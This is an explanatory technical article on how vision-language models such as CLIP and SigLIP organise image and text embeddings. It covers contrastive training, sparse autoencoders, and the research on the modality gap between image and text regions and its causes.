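# The linear structure of vision-language embedding spaces: how modality and shared meaning are organised

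## What is a joint embedding space, and what does "linear structure" mean?

A joint embedding space is a space where a model represents both images and texts as points, with a picture and a sentence about it close together. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Image and text embeddings have the same length, usually several hundred numbers, and each corresponds to an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with that many dimensions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and SigLIP, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, are the best-known models of this kind.

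The designers of these models chose the training task but did not assign meanings to parts of the space, such as a dimension for the difference between a picture and a sentence. Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards how the space is organised. Most start by assuming that its organisation is *linear*, meaning that it consists of directions they can measure separately and add together.

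### How CLIP learns to match images with texts

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, a text encoder turns each text into a vector, and a final linear step maps both into the joint space. CLIP then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding has length 1. For two such vectors, the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) equals the cosine of the angle between them. This *cosine similarity* is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

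Training works through batches of $N$ pairs. The program computes the cosine between every image and every text in the batch, which gives a table of $N \times N$ numbers where only the diagonal belongs to true pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the table has more than a billion entries. The task is to pick out each image's own text from all the texts in the batch, and each text's own image from all the images. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ for that of text $j$, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

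$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$. It is computed with an operation called *softmax*, which turns the cosines in one row of the table into positive numbers and divides the correct text's number by their sum. The second fraction does the same for one column. If every fraction were 1, the logarithms and the loss would be 0. The loss is called *contrastive* because it scores each true pair only relative to false ones.

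The factor $t$ is the inverse of the *temperature* and sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities. CLIP learns it during training, starting at 1/0.07 (about 14) with a ceiling of 100. Suppose that an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own text and 0.20 with the only other text in the batch. The right text gets a probability of 81 percent at the starting value and more than 99.99 percent at the ceiling, where a small difference in angle is enough to make the match nearly certain. Cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the cosines matters. The loss therefore does not require an image and its text to be at the same point. In practice, images and texts occupy separate regions, and researchers call this separation the *modality gap* (a *modality* is a kind of input, here image or text).

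SigLIP classifies each image-text pair separately as matching or not, instead of comparing it with the alternatives in the batch. The model computes $t\,x\cdot y+b$, and a sigmoid turns this score into the probability that the pair matches. The learned offset $b$ starts at −10, so an unrelated pair with a cosine near 0 begins with a probability near zero.

### How retrieval and classification read the space

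To find pictures of a dog on a surfboard, a program embeds that phrase, computes the cosine between its embedding and the stored embedding of every picture, and returns the pictures that score highest. This is called *retrieval*, and it also works from a picture to the texts that fit it.

*Zero-shot classification* sorts images into classes without labelled examples of those classes. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embedded the sentences and assigned each image to the class whose sentence had the highest cosine with it. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, their best model classified 76.2 percent of the images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. SigLIP is used the same way. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on realigning the image and text embeddings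 of such models, users typically apply a softmax over the classes even though SigLIP's training has none. The offset $b$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the softmax.

Both uses compare embeddings only through dot products. In classification, the embedding of each class sentence serves as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights define a direction, and the dot product measures how far the image embedding extends along it. Radford and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences for each class, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points over a single sentence. The average of many text vectors is therefore a useful vector too. This is a first reason to look for linear structure, but only a modest one, because a class sentence only has to score higher than the other class sentences on the right images. It can do that without pointing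 along the direction in which the images themselves vary.

### Directions, projections and subspaces

A *direction* is a vector of length one, used to measure embeddings. The measurement is called the embedding's *projection* onto the direction. For example, the projection of the embedding (0.6, 0.8) onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Its projection onto (0.8, −0.6) is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the embedding and this second direction are *orthogonal*, or at a right angle. If the second direction stood for "dog", measuring along it would detect no dog content in the embedding.

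Neither direction in the example lines up with a coordinate axis, and there is no reason a meaningful direction should. Rotating the whole space does not change any cosine, so the loss gives no special role to the individual entries of an embedding.

A *subspace* is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane. The embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) has length one. Its projection onto the plane is (0.48, 0.64, 0), with length 0.8, and the remainder (0, 0, 0.60) is orthogonal to the plane. The squared lengths of these two parts, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to one, so 64 percent of the embedding's squared length lies in the subspace. Removing a subspace from an embedding means keeping only the remainder.

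A space can hold only as many exactly orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more that are nearly orthogonal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hypothesis that models use this room to encode more concepts than they have dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random concept vectors can be nearly orthogonal in such spaces. A cosine near zero between two concept directions may therefore be due to chance, so a cosine well away from zero is more informative.

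### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* says that concepts correspond to directions, and that an embedding is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength:

$$a \approx \alpha_1\varphi_1+\alpha_2\varphi_2+\dots$$

The embedding of a photograph of a surfer might be the sum of a large amount of a "sea" direction, a moderate amount of a "surfboard" direction and a little of something else. For the methods that follow, the sum should also have few terms. Without requiring both meaningful directions and few terms, the claim would be true of any vector, because a vector with 500 entries is always exactly a weighted sum of 500 orthogonal directions, one for each coordinate.

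This is an assumption to test, and the evidence for it is mixed. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which linear directions best represent all concepts, from a weak one that covers only some. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Counterexamples include language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues are more critical of the weak version, arguing that no result can refute it as people usually state it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". They propose stating the claim for a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset. They also distinguish the claim that a linear formula can recover a feature from the vector from the claim that the model's later computation uses that feature, which people often conflate.

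Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether a change of concept shifts embeddings in a consistent direction in 46 image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models. They studied ten changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty, each in several visual settings. Two and three, for example, appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each setting, they paired each "two" image with a "three" image whose embedding was close to it, subtracted one embedding from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way more often than random differences would. The differences did so in 99.1 percent of the tests within a single setting, but a direction from one setting matched the differences in another setting in only 52.2 percent of the tests.

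Those percentages count every statistically detectable result, even weak ones. For one CLIP model, every comparison between settings passed the test on the change from two to three, yet the average cosines were 0.08 to 0.29 between settings, against 0.51 to 0.74 within them. The pairing is also approximate, which makes the directions less precise, because two photographs of hands differ in more than the number of fingers. Even so, the experiment distinguishes the claim that a concept has a direction from the claim that it has the same direction in every setting.

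### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

Sonthalia and colleagues chose their concepts in advance. *Dictionary learning* works the other way round and searches a large collection of embeddings for the directions that best account for them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, applied it to CLIP, SigLIP and two other vision-language models, with 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. One stacks the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for two further matrices such that

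$$A \approx ZD$$

Each row of $D$ is a learned direction, called an *atom*, and the atoms together form the *dictionary*. Each row of $Z$ is the *sparse code* of one embedding, a list of atom weights in which nearly all entries are zero.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that learns both matrices. Its encoder multiplies an embedding by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset, which gives one score for each atom. A selection rule keeps the largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each atom by its remaining score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the original embedding. None of these steps uses a list of concepts. People assign names such as "surfboard" afterwards, by looking at the inputs that give an atom its highest scores.

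The selection rule determines which atoms are active for each input. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) sets out the *TopK* rule, which keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on the language model GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million atoms. They preferred it to the older practice of penalising the size of the weights, which shrinks even the important ones towards zero.

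Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores in the whole batch, so some inputs can keep more scores than others. With two inputs and $k = 2$, four scores survive, of which three may come from a crowded beach scene and one from a plain caption. After training there is no batch to compare with, so the SAE applies a fixed threshold, which is the lowest surviving score in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. An atom that scores just below the threshold gets a weight of zero, even if its score is very close to that of an atom that fires. Papadimitriou and colleagues used BatchTopK for their main analyses.

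This example has three atoms, and the rule keeps two of them. The embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) from above represents the photograph of the surfer. To simplify the arithmetic, we use the atoms themselves as the encoder's weights and leave out the offset, so each score is the dot product of the embedding and an atom.

| Atom | Direction | Score | Weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | (1, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
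| sea | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.384 + 0.48 = 0.864 | 0.864 |
| dog | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.512 − 0.36 = 0.152 | 0 |

The sparse code is (0.48, 0.864, 0). The decoder computes 0.48 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.864 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives (0.48, 0.518, 0.691). The first entry is exact and the other two are off by 0.122 and 0.091, for a squared error of about 0.023. This equals the square of the discarded score, 0.152, because the three atoms are orthogonal. A real dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions (4,096 in one of Papadimitriou and colleagues' experiments), so the atoms overlap, and training has to find encoder weights that avoid counting the shared part twice.

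The *reconstruction error* of an SAE is this squared error added up over all embeddings. On its own the number is hard to judge, so researchers compare it with the error of a very lazy method that gives the average embedding $\bar{A}$ as its answer every time. In their summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Papadimitriou and colleagues define

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A-\bar{A}\rVert_F^2}$$

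where the double bars with the subscript $F$ and the square mean the sum of all squared entries. If the error averaged 0.023 per embedding and the embeddings lay at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, $R^2$ would be about 0.95. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the lazy method. *Sparsity* is the number of non-zero weights per embedding, two in the example. With all three atoms allowed the error would vanish, so an $R^2$ says little until one knows how many atoms the SAE spent on it.

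A high $R^2$ with few atoms does not show that the atoms mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could have atoms wherever they were needed and reconstruct each vector from a single atom without finding any structure. When the data mix images and texts, part of the distance to the common mean is the distance between the two groups, so an SAE can also gain some of its $R^2$ by encoding whether an input is an image or a text.

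### Modality and meaning

The photograph of the surfer and the caption "a man on a surfboard" should have similar embeddings because they share a subject, yet each embedding lies in the region of its own modality. The vectors therefore encode whether the input was an image or text. Is modality encoded in one direction, in a larger subspace, or in many atoms that also carry meaning?

The other question is whether the surfboard has the same direction in the photograph's embedding as in the caption's. Suppose it contributes a direction with weight 0.5 to each. If the two directions are the same, the surfboard adds 0.25 to the dot product of the embeddings. If they have a cosine of 0.6, it adds 0.15. It adds nothing only if they are orthogonal. CLIP's training could succeed with either of the first two arrangements, so we cannot tell from a good match between picture and caption which one the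 model has learned.

Counting shows why we cannot assume that a meaning has the same direction for images and texts. In a CLIP model, Sonthalia and colleagues found a fairly consistent direction from images of two rendered spheres to images of three, with an average cosine of 0.72. Radford and colleagues had earlier found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes of the same type. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a hint, but images may have a direction for number that number words do not share.

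## Why do image and text vectors occupy separate regions?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in CLIP and in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

To measure it, Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs from COCO and their captions. They averaged the image embeddings to get $\bar{x}$, averaged the text embeddings to get $\bar{y}$, and subtracted one mean from the other:

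$$\Delta = \bar{x}-\bar{y}$$

In CLIP, the difference between the mean image vector and the mean text vector has a length of 0.82. Its squared length, about 0.67, equals the average cosine between two images, plus the average cosine between two texts, minus twice the average cosine between an image and a text. The average cosine is therefore about 0.34 higher for two inputs of the same modality than for an image and a text.

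Researchers also train a linear classifier to distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings, because the distance between the means does not show whether the two regions overlap. On new examples, the classifier is right about half the time if the regions coincide and always right if a flat boundary separates them. The regions can be perfectly separable even when their means are very close, if both are thin in the direction that separates them.

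### Untrained encoders already produce separate cones

The gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues passed the COCO photographs and captions through encoders with random weights and computed the cosine between every pair of outputs from each encoder. The average was 0.99 for a ResNet, 0.72 for an image transformer and 0.67 for a text transformer. Random vectors would have cosines near 0, so each encoder's outputs lay within a narrow cone of directions, a pattern called the *cone effect*. Trained encoders of the same types had wider cones, with average cosines of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51 respectively.

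The narrowing comes from the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. The vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are orthogonal, but ReLU turns the first into (0.8, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. Liang and colleagues prove that a wide layer with random weights followed by ReLU very probably raises the cosine between two vectors, unless they already point in nearly the same direction. Each further layer repeats the effect. In their experiments, networks without nonlinear steps showed little narrowing.

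The random starting weights determine where an encoder's cone points. Liang and colleagues initialised one encoder with 25 different sets of random weights, gave it the same inputs each time, and got 25 distinct cones. CLIP's image and text encoders have separate weights, so their vectors occupy different regions even before training. The gap in an untrained CLIP model was 1.19.

A cone's apparent width also depends on the inputs. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding, which is near 0 for vectors spread around the whole sphere and 1 for vectors that all point the same way. This length was 0.70 for SigLIP's embeddings of everyday photographs and 0.97 for its embeddings of chest X-rays, which resemble each other much more. Gap sizes measured on different image collections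 are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why training does not bring the regions together

Training on matching pairs did not close the initial gap in CLIP. Liang and colleagues tested how the size of the gap affects the trained model's loss by moving all image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between their means. After each step they rescaled the vectors to length one and computed the loss again. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the regions moved closer. This rise gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, until closing the gap lowered the loss. When they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, higher temperatures also produced smaller gaps, and at 0.1 and 1 the gap shrank greatly or closed.

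The shift test moves all embeddings of a modality together, but training can move each one differently, so the lowest loss found in the test may not be the lowest the model could reach. Rescaling may also account for part of the rise in the loss. Moving the regions together shortens the vectors, and stretching them back to length one enlarges the differences between cosines (by about 20 percent, if the gap is at right angles to the variation within each modality). This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, which penalises errors more heavily.

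Mismatched pairs can help keep image and text vectors apart. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, with two images each closer to the other's text than to its own. At a low temperature, moving the texts towards the images raised the loss, as in CLIP. After they corrected the two mismatched pairs, moving the texts closer no longer raised the loss.

A smaller example shows why. Place an image on the equator of a globe and two texts at longitudes 15 degrees apart, one of them at the image's own longitude. If both texts are at the same latitude, the cosine between the image and a text is the cosine of that latitude times the cosine of the difference in longitude. Moving both texts towards the pole therefore reduces the difference between their cosines with the image. At a temperature of 0.01, the image's loss is:

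| | Both texts on the equator | Both texts at latitude 60° |
|---|---|---|
| The right text is closer | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| The wrong text is closer | 3.44 | 1.87 |

Separation raises the loss by 0.13 for an image whose own text is closer, and lowers it by 1.57 for an image whose own text is farther away. One mismatched image can therefore outweigh eleven well-matched ones. At a temperature of 1, the increase and the decrease are almost equal, so closing the gap lowers the total loss because most images are well matched. A gap makes every match less certain, which reduces the total loss at low temperatures if the model makes errors it cannot correct.

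Yaras, Chen and colleagues also examine temperature and mismatched pairs in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024). They object that an earlier experiment on toy data showed that temperature affects the gap but did not explain theoretically why a gap forms.

In real data, some of these errors come from wrong captions, but there is also a more general source. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to an *information imbalance* between images and texts, which *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) describes as the case where one caption suits several images. For example, two different photographs might both have the caption "a dog on a beach". The caption has a single embedding, which will usually be closer to one photograph than to the other. When the caption is paired with the more distant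 photograph, the wrong image is closer to it, even though the data is labelled correctly. Information imbalance may therefore be one cause of mismatched pairs rather than a competing explanation for the gap. It cannot be the only cause of a gap, because gaps also form in experiments without any captions.

### Gaps between encoders of the same kind

The initial cones are not necessary for a large gap, but they do make it larger. Liang and colleagues tested this by training two CLIP models from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. The first had the usual random initialisation, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75.

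Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also removed the difference between modalities. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and moved the two cones onto each other. At that point, a linear classifier could not identify which encoder had produced an embedding. They then trained the encoders on 2,048 photographs, pairing each photograph with itself. After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss had fallen to zero and the classifier identified the encoder correctly every time. They conclude that the separation comes from contrastive training with two encoders, and suggest calling it the *contrastive gap*.

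This gap was small, with a reported distance of only 0.06 between the means. Fahim and colleagues' formula squares the distance, but the range they give, 0 to 2, fits the unsquared distance. The comparable figure is therefore either 0.06 or its square root, 0.24, both far below CLIP's 0.82. The experiment shows that contrastive training can make two encoders distinguishable without a difference in modality, initial cones or mismatched pairs, but something else must account for most of the distance in CLIP.

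Fahim and colleagues think the number of dimensions contributes to the gap between image and text vectors. In three dimensions, training on 1,000 image-text pairs closed the gap. When they gave CLIP a new final layer and fine-tuned it, the gap grew from 0.10 in 32 dimensions to 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128. But Liang and colleagues had trained models from scratch with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions and found gaps of 0.34 to 0.35 in all of them. The fine-tuning was short, so it may have left the larger spaces further from convergence. It is therefore unclear whether more dimensions cause a larger gap.

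Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave both encoders the same starting weights. The encoders learned to match two versions of the same handwritten digit, each with its own random rotation, crop and noise. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' mean vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always tell which encoder had produced a vector. The distance fell to 0.07 as the temperature rose to 0.09. Above that temperature, the distance stayed about the same and the classifier did little better than guessing.

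This gap is much larger than the one Fahim and colleagues found, although the encoders started out even more alike. Errors left uncorrected by training could explain the difference. Fahim and colleagues paired identical photographs and trained until the loss was zero, whereas a badly cropped and rotated digit can easily resemble another digit more than its own partner. The experiments also used different data and encoders, so this is only a plausible explanation.

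It does fit the theory that Mager and colleagues propose. Write $a_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss for one image approaches

$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

This is zero if the image's own text has the highest cosine. Mager and colleagues assume that the encoders cannot achieve this for every image. For the remaining errors, training can still lower the loss by bringing all the cosines closer to their average, without changing their order. The texts then lie at similar angles to the image, as in the globe example. However, the argument does not show that these angles must be large. The cosines would also be nearly equal if all images and texts crowded together in one spot, and then there would be no gap.

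In CLIP's training, every false pair consists of an image and a text, so the loss never compares two images or two texts. Mager and colleagues tested how this affects the distance between the regions by swapping the image and the text in some of the pairs. A swapped text must then be matched to its own image among candidates that are mostly other texts. If the texts lie far from the images, the wrong candidates are closer than the right one, and the loss is high. With ordinary training, a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO had a gap of 0.88. Swapping 1 percent of the pairs, with a slightly higher starting temperature, reduced it to 0.12. This is good evidence that the missing comparisons within each modality allow the gap to persist.

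Mager and colleagues state their hypothesis too broadly when they attribute the gap to the loss and the independent encoders rather than to factors such as temperature. Their digit models had a substantial gap only at low temperatures, and when they raised the temperature to 0.70 while fine-tuning CLIP, the gap fell to 0.02. Independent encoders and a contrastive loss are evidently not enough to produce a substantial gap without a low temperature.

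### What the theories assume

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that if training reached the lowest possible loss, each image embedding would coincide with its text embedding, leaving no gap, and the pairs would spread evenly over the sphere. The proof assumes unlimited pairs, all in a single batch, and encoders that can place an embedding anywhere.

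Yi and colleagues then add cones to the model. Images and texts each follow a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, with points clustered around a central direction. However tight the clusters, the loss for the central pair is lowest when the two centres coincide. They conclude that the cone effect does not cause the gap. This is compatible with what Liang and colleagues found, because the theorem describes where the loss is lowest, while Liang and colleagues observed where training stopped. Training from different starting points can stop in different places even if the lowest loss is in the same place.

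Yi and colleagues instead attribute the separation to *dimensional collapse*, in which the embeddings vary in fewer directions than the space has. When they passed COCO through CLIP, they found collapse in both modalities, and the image and text subspaces only partly overlapped. The theorem applies when the images lie in one *hyperplane* (a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the space) and the texts in another, and the angle between the hyperplanes cannot fall below some minimum. On a globe, the images might lie on the equator and the texts on a tilted circle that crosses it at only two points. Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the angle between the image and text centres equals that minimum.

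Yi and colleagues argue that this identifies the true origin of the gap. But their proof assumes that the two modalities have already collapsed into different hyperplanes, at an angle that cannot close. It shows how a gap follows from that arrangement but doesn't explain why training would produce it.

Chowers and colleagues, who study the training process, agree that perfect alignment has the lowest loss, but many other arrangements come extremely close. At CLIP's final temperature, a cosine similarity 0.10 higher than those of the mismatched pairs is enough for a nearly certain match. Once every matching pair has this lead, the loss is almost flat, and training does little to bring the image and text vectors closer.

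The first theorem assumes that images and texts start as two tight clusters, much farther apart than they are wide. The texts closest to the images get a high probability of matching many images, including ones they do not belong to, so the next training step moves these texts away from the images. The farthest texts get too low a probability and move closer. Each cluster therefore flattens along the line between the two.

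The second theorem assumes that this flattening is complete, and that the probabilities assigned to each text add up to one across all images, and likewise for each image across all texts. The pulls along the line between the clusters then cancel out, so training aligns images and texts in all other directions but leaves the gap in place, at right angles to the variation in both modalities.

Chowers and colleagues tested the first assumption on 50 random starts of CLIP and found that the clusters were tight compared with the distance between them. The condition on the probabilities has weaker support, since in their simulation it held approximately in the later stages of training but not at the start. The proofs also treat each embedding as a point that can move freely, but real training changes an encoder's weights, which moves many embeddings at once. Because the theory starts with two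 distant clusters, it can explain why an existing gap persists but not why a gap formed between the identical encoders of Mager and colleagues.

### Is dimensional collapse necessary?

Chowers and colleagues claim that dimensional collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. They are arguing against an earlier proposal by Zhang and colleagues that the embeddings have already collapsed *before* training, so they do not directly contradict Yi and colleagues. In their simulations, both clusters start with equal variance in every direction and still end up with a gap. The simulations are small, but one counterexample is enough to show that initial collapse is not necessary.

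These simulations do not show that a gap can form without any collapse, because training quickly removes the variation along the line between the clusters, which is itself a collapse by one dimension. Yi and colleagues assume collapse as a fixed limit on the encoders, while Chowers and colleagues derive a form of it from the loss. The flattened clusters lie in parallel planes, whereas the hyperplanes of Yi and colleagues cross at an angle. In both accounts, however, the modalities lose variation in some direction and then cannot meet.

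The claim that collapse is not sufficient is easier to accept. If images and texts both collapsed into the *same* hyperplane, they could still align perfectly within it, since a hyperplane is just a space with one dimension fewer. The second theorem of Chowers and colleagues also requires both flat clusters and the condition on the probabilities, because without that condition the gap could still change.

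### Which causes can hold together?

Most of the proposed causes are compatible because they act at different stages. Separate random weights place images and text in different regions before training. The loss then flattens the two clusters but has little effect on the distance between them. At low temperatures, errors that training cannot remove may keep the regions apart or even create a new gap, and captions that fit several images would keep producing such errors. The experiments show that a gap can occur without initial cones, without mismatched captions, or without a difference in modality.

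It is less clear how much each cause contributes in CLIP itself. The explanation from errors has a particular difficulty. If less certain matches lowered CLIP's loss, training could have produced them by raising the learned temperature. Instead, the temperature fell to 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's designers allowed, which suggests that sharper matches lowered the loss on its training data. Errors may therefore explain the gap better in small experiments with a fixed temperature than in the original model, where the initial cones and the nearly flat loss could matter more.

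The proofs of Yi, Chowers, Mager and their colleagues all concern CLIP's softmax loss, which depends on differences between cosines. Restrepo and colleagues found a persistent distance between the image and text means in SigLIP as well. SigLIP's sigmoid loss scores each pair separately, but it includes a learned offset $b$, so lowering every cosine by the same amount has no effect on the loss if $b$ rises to compensate. The loss therefore allows a gap too, though we cannot tell from this whether the gap forms in the same way as in CLIP.

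## Is modality one direction or a larger subspace?

If every image embedding differed from its caption's embedding by the same vector, modality would take up a single direction. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, propose this simple model. With $x$ for the embedding of an image, $y$ for that of its caption and $g$ for a constant gap vector, it says

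$$x = y + g$$

The model also requires $g$ to be orthogonal to the differences between image embeddings. Content then varies only in directions orthogonal to $g$, so a step along $g$ changes only the modality.

### How constant is the offset?

Zhang and colleagues subtracted each COCO caption's CLIP embedding from that of its photograph. The differences had an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with their mean. Because 0.70 squared is 0.49, only about half of the squared length of a typical difference lies along the mean's direction, and the rest varies from pair to pair. Averaging the images and captions for each kind of object raises the cosine to 0.94, so a constant offset describes class averages well but single pairs poorly.

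One test of whether the gap is orthogonal to content measured the cosine between the gap and each image's deviation from the mean image. The average was 0.00, but it had to be near zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The spread of 0.06 around that average is more informative. It implies that the gap direction holds about 0.4 percent of the variation among images, compared with 0.2 percent for an average direction in CLIP's 512 dimensions. Images vary little along the gap, but no less than along most other directions.

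Zhang and colleagues prove that sentences can perfectly replace photographs for testing image classifiers if the offset is constant and orthogonal to content, and the images average to zero in all other directions. All images then have the same coordinate along $g$, so it cannot help a linear classifier tell them apart, and a penalty on large weights drives the classifier's weight along $g$ to zero.

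A linear classifier trained to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs scored 0.68 on photographs and 0.54 on captions. The score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The two scores would have been equal if the modalities differed by an exact constant offset. Subtracting each modality's mean raised the caption score to 0.62, so the gap between the means caused part of the drop. A constant offset can't explain the remaining difference, some of which may come from captions that leave out objects.

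### Why a constant offset leaves rankings intact

Let $u$ be a vector of length one along the gap. Write the image embedding as $x = x_\perp + a\,u$ and the embedding of caption $j$ as $y_j = y_{j\perp} + b\,u$, where the parts marked $\perp$ are orthogonal to $u$. Then

$$x\cdot y_j = x_\perp\cdot y_{j\perp} + ab$$

The term $ab$ is the same for every caption, so it shifts all the scores equally and changes neither their order nor CLIP's softmax probabilities. This argument makes weaker assumptions than Zhang and colleagues' model, since the captions must share the coordinate $b$ but an image and its caption can have different content.

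For example, let the third coordinate stand for modality, and take an image with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its dot product with caption A is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.288 − 0.64 = −0.352.

| Caption | Embedding | Full product | Third coordinate removed | Removed, then rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.48, 0.36, −0.8) | −0.352 | 0.288 | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |
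| C | (0.28, 0, −0.96) | −0.6 | 0.168 | 1 |

Captions A and B have the same modality coordinate (the third), so removing it leaves A's lead over B at 0.288. The coordinate's contribution to the scores cancels only among candidates of the same modality. If the collection also contained an unrelated image at (0, 0.6, 0.8), that image would score 0.64 and rank above every caption. Without the modality coordinate, it would score 0 and rank below caption A.

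Removing a coordinate shortens the vectors, and programs often rescale them to length one before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't change the order of A and B, because both keep a length of 0.6. Caption C has a larger modality coordinate and keeps a length of only 0.28, so rescaling increases its score much more, and C then ranks above A.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured this effect in CLIP and SigLIP models. They removed the direction along which images and texts together vary most, which nearly coincides with the mean difference, and then matched photographs with captions in two standard collections. They calculated the share of queries with a correct answer in the top 1, 5 and 10 results, and averaged the three shares. This average started at 0.85 and fell by 0.07 when they removed the direction, and by 0.14 when they also rescaled the vectors.

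If the offset were constant, removing this direction without rescaling would not have made retrieval worse. The candidates must therefore differ in their coordinate along the direction, and the difference helps retrieval. Sharma and Saxena's correction supports this. They multiplied each rescaled score by a power of the candidate's length after removal and before rescaling, which brought the measure back up from 0.71 to 0.84. A power of one would only undo the rescaling of the candidates. Their formula gives a power above one, which also approximates the contribution of the deleted coordinate, because the remaining length of a unit vector shows how large that coordinate was. Much of the recovery may therefore come from restoring information that would be irrelevant under the simple model.

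### One direction and a few coordinates

The difference between the image and text means is a single vector, so within one dataset it always has exactly one direction. Sharma and Saxena found that, in 23 combinations of model and dataset, the direction along which all embeddings together vary most accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared mean difference. Modality is thus the largest source of variation in the joint space, and that direction of greatest variation was enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Sharma and Saxena limit their claim to the means, not the whole distributions.

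The offset also depends on the data. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean image and mean text embeddings of LAION, a collection of web images and texts, from the corresponding COCO embeddings. For the smaller of their two CLIP models, this only reduced the distance between the COCO means from 0.81 to 0.35. The LAION offset had a length of 0.72, which implies a cosine of about 0.90 between the LAION and COCO offsets. The same calculation for their other five models gives cosines from 0.75 to 0.93. Sharma and Saxena found a stable direction in 62 of 63 comparisons between datasets, so the offset may change more between web texts and written photo captions than between the standard collections they used.

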